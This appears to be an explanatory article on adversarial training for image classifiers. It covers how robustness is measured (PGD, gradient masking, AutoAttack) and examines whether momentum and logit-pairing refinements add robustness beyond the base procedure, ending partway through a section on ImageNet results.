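# Do refinements to adversarial training add robustness beyond the base procedure?

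## Adversarial training and how a gain in robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model resist inputs altered to fool it. Researchers developed it mostly on image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". An attack algorithm alters each training picture so that the network is likely to misclassify it, and the network then learns from the altered picture with the correct label. Since 2017, many papers have added to this procedure (momentum, a penalty on the network's outputs, layers that filter out noise, a reconstruction of the image before classification) and reported a more robust model. It is often hard to tell how much of the reported gain comes from the addition, because robustness is difficult to measure and the usual mistakes make a model look more robust than it is.

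### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. In most work on images, it caps the change to any single pixel value (formally, the ℓ∞ norm of the change). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8. That budget is customary for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, 4/255 is common.

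Real attackers don't have to stay within this budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the budget matches real threats poorly but defend it as a research tool. They argue that a precise limit lets experiments refute a claim of robustness, and that a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

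The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and any defence built around it. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's answers. They can either search by trial and error or use a transfer attack, which means making adversarial examples on a substitute model in the hope that they also fool the real one. Nearly all claims about adversarial training concern white-box attackers. This follows the principle from cryptography that a defence should hold even when its design is public, though it may keep small, replaceable secrets such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input.

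An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar, and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is not very informative. Untargeted attacks are harder to defend against, so a model's accuracy can be higher under a targeted attack than under an untargeted one.

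A linear model with two inputs shows how small changes can cause errors. Suppose the model computes the score 2x₁ − x₂, its answer is correct whenever the score is positive, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε = 0.1. Lowering x₁ by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.2, and raising x₂ by 0.1 reduces it by another 0.1. The total reduction is 0.3, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1). No permitted change can lower the score further, because each input has already moved as far as allowed in the harmful direction. An input with a score of 0.5 is therefore still classified correctly under every permitted attack, while one with a score of 0.25 can fall to −0.05 and be misclassified.

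Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that this loss grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a linear model's weights average 0.01 in size, changing each value by 8/255 can move the model's score by about 0.96. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough near a given image for small changes to add up in the same way. Their single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to each pixel value and shifts every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM fooled one network on 89.4% of the test images. Training a network of the same kind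 on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images cut that to 17.9%.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

A single step leaves room for a better attack, and a network can learn to resist the step without resisting anything stronger. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found exactly this with FGSM training at large budgets: the network overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness to an attack of several steps. They put the goal into one formula:

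min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε.

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and δ the perturbation. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets to find the permitted perturbation that makes the loss largest, and the trainer solves the outer minimization to find weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

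For the inner problem Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is slightly misleading, as the attack climbs the loss. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply it does so. The sign function keeps only the direction, α is the size of the step, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of size 2, so a pixel with the value 100 may move between 92 and 108. If it starts at 105 and the loss rises with brightness, the first step takes it to 107. The second would take it to 109, but the projection brings it back to 108. It stays there unless changes elsewhere in the picture reverse the sign of its gradient.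 In the linear example the signs never change, so PGD moves straight to the worst corner. In a deep network they do change, which is why repeated small steps find adversarial examples that a single large step misses.

In each training step, the trainer draws a batch of images, gives each a random start within the budget and runs seven PGD steps against the current network. The trainer then computes the loss on the resulting images, with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This changes the network slightly, so the trainer has to run a new attack for the next batch. A step takes seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, or roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. Much of the later literature is about how to deal with this added computation.

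Danskin's theorem implies that lowering the loss on these images also lowers the worst-case loss, provided the function is smooth and the inner maximum can be found exactly. Neither condition holds for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at almost the same loss, which suggested that one run does about as well as many. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and therefore that a network able to withstand PGD would also withstand other such attacks.

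Their CIFAR-10 result became the reference point for later work. They used a network ten times wider than a standard one, because small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing useful. It classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. At ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Transfer attacks did less harm. Accuracy was 64.2% on PGD images made on a separately trained copy of the robust network, and 86.0% on those made on a copy with ordinary training, which is close to its accuracy on clean images. Larger models trained with more data have since gone well past 60% robust accuracy, but these figures still show how much robust accuracy depends on the attack used, since the same network could be reported at anything from 46%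 to 86%.

### Why an attack can only set an upper bound

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) strictly defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, and no efficient general method is known. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but when an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist that a better attack would have found. The measured share is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

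Certified methods prove that no adversarial example exists around a given image, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. This bound is often far below the true value unless the designers trained the network to make such proofs easier. Occasionally it nearly meets the upper bound from attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested an MNIST model with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and their attacks could not reduce its accuracy below 93.96%. Its true robust accuracy on that test set therefore lies within a range of 0.64 points. The disputed CIFAR-10 models seldom have bounds this close.

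Training can also make the attack less effective instead of making the model more robust. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) warned that any attack only approximates the true worst case, so a model can do well against the attack but poorly in the worst case. When they attacked several published defences with gradient-free search methods, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

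The common mechanism is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead the attack to them. Athalye and his colleagues traced it to three causes. Some defences contain an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Some add randomness, so that a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. Others pass the image through so many computations in a row that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. Of the nine defences they surveyed from one leading conference in 2018, seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one in part. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

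Testers can check for signs of masking. Black-box attacks should not succeed more often than white-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Multi-step attacks should beat single-step ones, and random guessing within the budget should not find adversarial examples that PGD missed. A larger budget should lower accuracy, and an unlimited one should reduce it to zero, because the attacker could replace the picture with one of another class. Results that break these rules suggest that the attack is faulty.

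Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to handle operations without a useful gradient. For example, a defence might compress each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Compression involves rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. With BPDA, the attacker computes the prediction using the unmodified defended model, but replaces the compression step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient backwards. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is close enough because a compressed image looks much like the original. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps, but it succeeds over many of them.

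Testing a defence that makes random choices requires expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker samples the defence's random choices many times, computes a gradient for each sample and follows the average gradient, which produces an image that fools the model under most samples. One defence in the survey resized each ImageNet picture at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and judged an attack over all the random patterns computationally impossible, but EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%.

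### AutoAttack

Evaluators have to adapt BPDA and EOT to each defence, so the quality of the evaluation depends on their skill and patience. Croce and Hein wanted a test that would not depend on the evaluator. Their AutoAttack, now commonly used to measure robustness, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at fixed points among its 100 iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found. One of the two attacks uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is extremely confident.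 Multiplying a network's logits, the raw class scores, by a large constant makes it extremely confident without changing its decisions or making it more robust. On one extremely confident CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack.

The other run of Auto-PGD therefore uses a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form it is

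−(logit of the correct class − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

Multiplying all the logits by a thousand does not change this ratio. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. This variant beat the untargeted one in almost every CIFAR and ImageNet test. FAB, one of the remaining two attacks, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification and succeeds if that change is within the budget. The other, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. It needs no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

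The attacks succeed on different images, so the combination is stronger than any one of them. On the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, the best single attack left 44.28% accuracy and all four together left 44.04%, compared with a previously reported 47.04%. The conjecture about PGD therefore held up fairly well for the base procedure, but much less well for many successors. For all but one of 49 models without random components, Croce and Hein obtained a lower accuracy than the original papers reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. Several models with claimed record robustness scored below plain adversarial training.

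AutoAttack, too, gives only an upper bound on robustness. *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard built on it, excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because no standard attack handles those reliably. Testing these models, or any unusual design, requires an adaptive attack, which is made for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks to break thirteen published defences, most of which had already passed some adaptive test by their own designers. The paper concludes that this work cannot be automated.

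Six years on, AutoAttack is still the basis of the leaderboard, though it has competition. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built ensembles of attacks that search for the smallest change that causes an error. For per-pixel budgets, these ensembles came at least as close to the worst case as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models. The researchers also object to judging models at a single value of ε. When they changed the per-pixel budget from the standard value on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places in the ranking. A refinement that is ahead by a point at 8/255 may be behind at 4/255 or 12/255, and few papers report enough results to check this.

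### How small a gain can one detect?

Even with a perfect attack, measured robust accuracy would have statistical noise, because a test set is a sample. If a model's true robust accuracy is p and the test uses n images, the standard error of the measured figure is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 50%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on a subset of 1,000. The 95% interval is about plus or minus 1 point with the full set and 3 points with the subset. Subsets of that size are common where attacks are slow. Croce and Hein used the whole test set for most models but only 1,000 images for ImageNet and for one randomised defence that was slow to evaluate.

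Testing two models on the same images gives a more precise measure of the gap between them, because most images are easy for both or hopeless for both and cancel out. If the models differ in outcome on 10% of the images, the standard error of the gap is about 0.3 points with 10,000 images and 1 point with 1,000. This standard error reflects only the choice of test images. Training runs with different random seeds also produce different networks, so if a paper reports only one run of each version, readers cannot separate the effect of the refinement from random variation between runs. A half-point gain from single runs on 1,000 images is therefore not evidence that a refinement improves robustness.

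### Two questions for every refinement

One question is whether a refinement beats an equally well-tuned base procedure. Testing this requires the same network, data and budget for both, and comparable effort in choosing the learning rate, the number of attack steps and when to stop training. Stopping matters because robust accuracy on test images can fall late in training while the training loss still improves, which researchers call robust overfitting. The comparison figure also has to be current. Carlini and colleagues insist that if a defence claimed 99% and a later attack cut it to 80%, every subsequent paper should use 80% for comparison.

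The other question is whether the refinement gives any robustness without adversarial training. Answering it requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributed. The attack has to suit the method that remains after the removal.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences with masked gradients, added no robustness either alone or in combination with adversarial training. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training. When Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA, with a smooth ramp in place of the hard steps, accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combination. Adversarial training without the encoding achieved 47%. The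 encoding reduced robustness because it blocked the attack used in training, so the network learned to resist only weak adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of the combined defences they examined were also less robust than adversarial training on its own.

A method's effect on an ordinarily trained network can differ from its effect on an adversarially trained one. A new optimiser or a different penalty in the loss may do nothing for an ordinarily trained network and still help an adversarially trained one, which makes it a useful refinement. PixelDefend, a defence that uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, shows the opposite pattern. It kept 9% accuracy under attack on an ordinarily trained network, a small gain, but added no robustness to an adversarially trained one.

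## Momentum in the attack and in the optimiser, from 2017

Momentum is a common addition to algorithms that follow a gradient in small steps. The algorithm keeps a running total of past gradients and moves in the direction of the total, so a single unusual gradient doesn't reverse its direction. Adversarial training uses two such algorithms, the attack and the optimiser that adjusts the network's weights. Momentum is standard in the optimiser, and it was first added to the attack to fool models that the attacker cannot inspect.

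### An attack designed for transfer

The starting point was iterative FGSM, which is essentially PGD without the random start. It almost always fools the network whose gradients it follows, but its images often fail on other networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, put this down to a kind of overfitting, in which the attack settles in a local maximum of the loss that is peculiar to one network. Their remedy, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), replaces the current gradient with an accumulated one, g:

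gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it gives each step's gradient the same total weight, however steep the loss is at that point. The decay factor μ sets how much the earlier gradients count. With μ = 0 the method reduces to iterative FGSM, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the normalised gradients so far. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so the total perturbation cannot exceed the budget.

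Suppose the normalised gradient at one pixel is +0.5, then −0.3, then +0.4. (Real values are far smaller, because their absolute values sum to 1 across the image, but only their relative size matters here.) Plain sign steps go up, down and up, which leaves the pixel one step above where it began. With μ = 1, the accumulated values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, which are all positive, so the pixel goes up three times. With any μ below 0.6, the second accumulated value would be negative and the second step would go down. In a real attack, the later gradients would also differ between the two methods, because they produce different intermediate images.

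Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They made adversarial examples on the Inception v3 network and tried them on Inception v4. Iterative FGSM succeeded on 22.8% of the pictures and MI-FGSM on 48.8%. Single-step FGSM, at 28.2%, also transferred better than iterative FGSM. On Inception v3, both iterative attacks succeeded every time. A decay factor of about 1 gave the best transfer.

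The researchers offer two explanations. Momentum made successive steps point in more similar directions, which may carry the attack past local maxima that other networks don't share. Steadier directions also make the total change to the image larger within the same per-pixel limit, as in the example above, where the pixel moved three steps instead of one.

Momentum also made attacks more successful against networks with some adversarial training, though the benefit was smaller. These networks had learned from adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks as well as on themselves. When Dong and colleagues attacked six networks at once and tested the resulting images on a seventh, adversarially trained network, adding momentum raised the success rate from 18.7% to 40.3%. The method won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

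Later variants mostly change where the attacker measures the gradient. NI-FGSM looks ahead along the accumulated direction and takes the gradient there. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposed two more variants. PI-FGSM looks ahead along the previous step's gradient only, and EMI-FGSM averages the gradients at 11 points along that line. When attacks built on Inception v3 were tried on Inception v4, the success rate was 44.5% for MI-FGSM, 51.9% for NI-FGSM, 60.2% for PI-FGSM and 72.7% for EMI-FGSM. EMI-FGSM needs 11 gradients for every step, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022) describes another variant, VMI-FGSM, which corrects the current gradient by how much gradients varied in the previous iteration. All of these variants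 aim to improve transfer. On the network under direct attack, all four methods that Wang and colleagues compared succeeded on 100% of the pictures.

### Does momentum make a stronger white-box attack?

Transfer matters little for adversarial training, because the trainer has full access to the network and needs the images that are worst for that network at that moment. Robust networks are a better test of whether momentum helps find these images, because attacks with and without momentum both reach a 100% success rate on an undefended network.

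Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, tried FGSM, iterative FGSM, its momentum version (MI-FGSM) and PGD on ImageNet, and found PGD the strongest white-box attack of the four. They trained their own networks with 30-step PGD. They mention the ranking in a footnote without figures. The comparison does not isolate momentum, because MI-FGSM as Dong and colleagues defined it lacks PGD's random start, which could explain some or all of PGD's lead.

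Croce and Hein ran a cleaner comparison while developing AutoAttack, testing PGD with and without momentum at three fixed step sizes on 43 models trained for robustness to per-pixel changes. PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 most often produced the lowest accuracy, but its lead was slight on average, and the best version varied from model to model. In a separate test on four robust models, plain PGD was clearly weaker on MNIST but otherwise behaved much like PGD with momentum, and the step size mattered more. Their own Auto-PGD uses a mild form of momentum. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move, which keeps some of the earlier direction while the steps are still large.

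Anyone who measures robustness with AutoAttack is therefore already using momentum. Momentum looks less promising in multi-step training, since an attack that finds roughly the same worst cases should have roughly the same effect on training. That is an inference from attacks of 100 steps or more on finished models, whereas training attacks commonly run for about ten steps. Dong and colleagues did not train a defence on their examples, so their results don't show whether momentum helps in training. The most direct evidence on momentum in a training attack comes from single-step training.

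### Momentum in the optimiser

The optimiser estimates the gradient for the weights from a small batch of images, so the estimate varies from batch to batch. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum keeps a running total v for each weight. At every update, it replaces v with 0.9v plus the new gradient, then moves the weight in the opposite direction to v. If the gradient stays the same, v grows to ten times the gradient. If the gradient flips sign at every update, v settles at about half the gradient's size. The optimiser therefore moves quickly in consistent directions and damps oscillations.

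Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared optimisers on CIFAR-10 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 against PGD at ε = 8/255 and measured robustness with AutoAttack.

| Optimiser | Clean accuracy | Under 10-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 82.83% | 53.78% | 48.22% |
| Adam | 83.20% | 48.87% | 44.04% |
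| AdamW | 81.68% | 46.58% | 42.39% |

Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient slightly ahead along the accumulated direction, is 0.2 points better under PGD and 0.3 points worse under AutoAttack. These differences are too small and inconsistent to favour either method. Adam has the highest clean accuracy in the table but loses about 4.5 points of robust accuracy, a loss that a developer would miss by tracking only clean accuracy.

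Adam also keeps a running average of past gradients, so its lower robustness cannot be attributed to a lack of momentum. It differs from SGD with momentum mainly in rescaling the step for each weight separately. Its starting learning rate was 0.0001, against 0.1 for SGD, and a different value might have narrowed the gap. The comparison has no run without momentum, so it cannot show how much momentum contributes. It does show that SGD with momentum was already the default for adversarial training, and that replacing it with Adam can reduce robustness by more than many refinements are reported to add. A paper that trains its own method with SGD and the base procedure with Adam would report a gain of several points even if the method had no effect.

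### Momentum in single-step training

Momentum in the attack has a clearer purpose when the goal is to save computation. Training on single-step FGSM examples needs far fewer gradients than training on PGD examples, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD rises for a number of epochs (passes through the training set) and then suddenly drops to zero.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked robustness on CIFAR-10 over 110 epochs of training. Robustness collapsed at epoch 20 with plain FGSM, and at epoch 74 when the FGSM step started from a random point. In both runs, the training examples stopped fooling the network at about the time robustness collapsed. Training with two PGD steps did not collapse, which suggested that a better starting point for the last step might be enough to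 prevent it.

A second step requires computing another gradient, so Jia and colleagues reused old perturbations. One version starts from the perturbations of the previous batch, although these belong to different images. Another starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch. The momentum version stores a running total of signed gradients for each image across all epochs and uses it to update that image's starting point. They also added a penalty to the loss equal to the squared distance between the network's outputs on the starting image and on the adversarial example. Their ablation on ResNet-18 separates the effects of the two changes. Each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best point in training and at the end.

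| Starting point | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.07% / 0.00% | 46.80% / 46.80% |
| Previous batch | 43.30% / 42.08% | 47.47% / 47.17% |
| Previous epoch | 43.39% / 42.84% | 47.94% / 46.83% |
| Momentum over all epochs | 43.99% / 43.26% | 49.00% / 49.00% |

Momentum was one of several changes that each prevented training from collapsing. The others were starting from the previous batch, starting from the previous epoch, and adding the penalty to a random start. At the best point in training, momentum adds 0.6 points over the previous-epoch start without the penalty and 1.1 points with it. The penalty adds 5 points to the momentum version.

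Even the small gain from momentum is doubtful, because under the published formulas the momentum start should almost always be identical to the previous-epoch start. Each epoch multiplies the running total for every pixel value by 0.3, then adds +1 or −1. Even if all earlier signs agreed, the total would reach only about 1.43 (1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …), which shrinks to 0.43 before the next sign is added. The total therefore always takes the newest sign, unless the new gradient is exactly zero. Either the code departs from the printed formulas, or the difference between the last two rows of the table is random variation between training runs.

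The paper's main comparison is with multi-step PGD training, which reached 48.68% under AutoAttack at its best point and 48.93% at the end. The momentum version with the penalty reached 49.00% in 73 minutes instead of 265. A lead of 0.3 points or less is too small to count as higher robustness, and PGD training was ahead by 0.3 points under another strong attack, C&W (Carlini and Wagner). PGD training also used no penalty, and without it the momentum version is 4.7 points behind. A well-designed single-step method can therefore match PGD training on this network in just over a quarter of the time, but momentum accounts for little of that result. NuAT, a single-step method that uses a different penalty and no momentum in the attack, scored 49.09% in the same test.

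On CIFAR-100, the momentum version scored 25.67% and PGD training 25.48%. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, 17.56% against 16.00%, but the momentum version again included the penalty. On full ImageNet, Jia and colleagues used the previous-batch version instead, because the momentum version has to store a perturbation for every training image.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues followed up with *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), where they argue that a simple running total also collects gradients from failed attacks, which limits the gain in robustness. They weight each new gradient by the attack's current success rate, so failing attacks add little to the total. Of the starting points they compared on CIFAR-10, the weighted total gave the most robustness against every attack tested. The full method also averages the network's weights over training, so its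 overall results do not measure the effect of momentum alone.

Other remedies for the collapse do not require storing past perturbations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, prevented it on CIFAR-10 by blanking out 30% of the pixels before computing the attack, by making the first layer sample the image more coarsely, by using smoother activation functions, or by penalising large weights in the first layer. Each gave between 42.8% and 44.4% under AutoAttack, about the same as momentum without the penalty. Their best result was 46.4%, below the 48.2% they measured for ten-step PGD training. In their runs, training from a random start did not collapse either, and finished at 41.0%. Jia and colleagues (2022) also trained with the same basic method for 110 epochs, but their run ended at zero, so the collapse depends on details of the training setup.

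None of these experiments shows that momentum alone adds robustness. Momentum in the training attack cannot be tested without adversarial training, because the attack is part of that training. Optimiser momentum can be tested separately, but attacks easily defeat ordinary image classifiers, which are commonly trained with it. The random-start run that ended at 0.00% under AutoAttack used SGD with a momentum of 0.9, so momentum did not protect that run either.

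## Logit pairing: the claim of 2018 and its retests

In the single-step method of Jia and colleagues, a penalty on the distance between two sets of outputs added far more robustness than momentum did. Logit pairing, introduced in 2018, is an earlier penalty of the same kind. It adds a term to the training loss and leaves the attack and the optimiser unchanged. Its designers reported that it raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from a few percent to more than 25%. They also reported that two versions, which need less computation because they use no adversarial examples, came close to the robustness of adversarial training on small images. Two other groups retested these claims before the end of 2018.

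### Three penalties on the logits

Let f(x) be the list of logits that the network gives to a clean image x, and let x′ be the adversarial version of that image. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) minimises

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x′, y) + λ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖².

The first two terms are the usual cross-entropy losses on the clean and the adversarial image. With α = ½ they give the half-and-half training that the designers mainly recommended, and with α = 0 they give the base procedure of Mądry and colleagues. The last term is the sum of squared differences between the two images' logits, weighted by λ.

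"Adversarial Logit Pairing" argued that adversarial training leaves out useful information. The procedure trains the network to answer "cat" for a cat picture altered to be classified as a dog, but nothing in the loss links the altered picture to the original. The pairing term adds that link.

The other two penalties use only clean images, with random noise added during training. Clean logit pairing picks two random images x₁ and x₂ and adds λ · ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖² to their classification losses. Logit squeezing drops the pairs and adds λ · ‖f(x)‖², which penalises large logits directly. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the designers introduced clean pairing to find out what pairing contributes without adversarial training.

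Clean pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired images, even when the pair is a cat and a truck, which the network ought to tell apart. The network can classify both images correctly and keep the penalty low only by keeping those differences small. For two images drawn independently, the expected squared difference in a logit is twice that logit's variance, so clean pairing penalises the spread of each logit across images, while squeezing penalises each logit's squared size. The two methods are therefore closely related, and neither is directly connected with adversarial examples.

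Even so, the reported results were good. On MNIST, squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under PGD, against 93.2% for adversarial training, while the noise alone brought accuracy to about 25%. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, clean pairing kept 39.1%, against 44.4% for adversarial training. Both penalties add almost no computation to ordinary training.

### How much of the benefit is shrinkage?

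A network can reduce the pairing penalty without becoming more robust. Suppose a three-class network gives a clean image the logits 4, 0 and −2, and gives its adversarial version 2, 1 and −1. The differences are 2, −1 and −1, so the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the network halves every logit, the clean image gets 2, 0 and −1, the adversarial one gets 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the penalty falls to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Halving keeps the logits in the same order on every input, so no prediction changes and the network is exactly as robust as before.

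Halving the logits makes the network less confident, which raises the average cross-entropy over the two images from 0.18 to 0.39. But the weighted penalty (λ = 0.5) drops from 3 to 0.75, so the total loss falls from about 3.2 to 1.1. Minimising this loss therefore strongly pushes the logits to shrink, whether or not that helps against attacks.

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, made this point by expanding the square:

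‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² = ‖f(x)‖² + ‖f(x′)‖² − 2 f(x)·f(x′).

In the example, this is 20 + 6 − 20 = 6. The first two terms are logit squeezing, applied to the clean image and then to the adversarial one, and only the third term compares the two.

They then measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. Adding ALP to adversarial training cut the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. To test whether this shrinkage helps, they also added squeezing to adversarial training without pairing. At the best strength, squeezing recovered slightly more than half of ALP's gain under ten-step PGD. Adding squeezing on top of ALP lowered robust accuracy at every strength they tried, which makes sense if ALP already squeezes enough.

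Shrinking a trained network's logits doesn't change its decisions, so any real benefit must come from how the penalty changes the weights learned during training. Part of the benefit could also be an illusion, if the penalty makes the network harder to attack with PGD. Summers and Dinneen tested for this with a much longer PGD attack and with SPSA, which estimates the gradient's direction from the network's outputs at randomly shifted inputs. The budget was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under 8/255.

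| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA (1,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, clean images only | 86.9% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined logit regularisation | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

ALP leads adversarial training by 3.1 points under 1,000 steps of PGD and by 0.7 points under SPSA. If the two networks disagree on about 10% of the images, the standard error of the second gap is 1 point, so it is compatible with no gain. Summers and Dinneen concluded that ALP and their own combined method probably mask gradients to some degree, which even 1,000 steps of PGD cannot detect, but that part of the gain is real. Their evidence for a real gain is stronger for the combined method, which leads by 2.5 points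 under SPSA but has 7 points lower clean accuracy.

The combined method uses separate terms for pairing and squeezing, trains on blends of two images, and applies label smoothing. Label smoothing replaces the target "100% cat" with something like "90% cat, with the rest shared among the other classes", so training no longer drives the logits far apart. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) had proposed label smoothing and squeezing as easy ways to imitate adversarial training, because all three make the logits smaller. In Summers and Dinneen's test, label smoothing alone on clean images gave 41.7% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, within 5 points of adversarial training. The table shows how that figure changed under longer attacks. On CIFAR-100, 20 steps reduced a label-smoothed network's accuracy to 0.2%.

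ALP's gain also varied by dataset. Against 20-step PGD, ALP raised accuracy by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.3 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on SVHN, while clean accuracy fell by 1.8, 5.3 and 2.8 points, respectively.

### The ImageNet claim and the released model

The most striking claim for ALP concerned ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, four times the value now common. Under ten-step targeted PGD, a network trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images reportedly reached 3.9% accuracy, and adding ALP raised this to 27.9%. The best earlier defence had reached 1.5%. Much of the apparent gain may reflect a poor baseline, since Xie and colleagues later trained ImageNet networks without pairing and got well above 27.9% under a ten-step attack.

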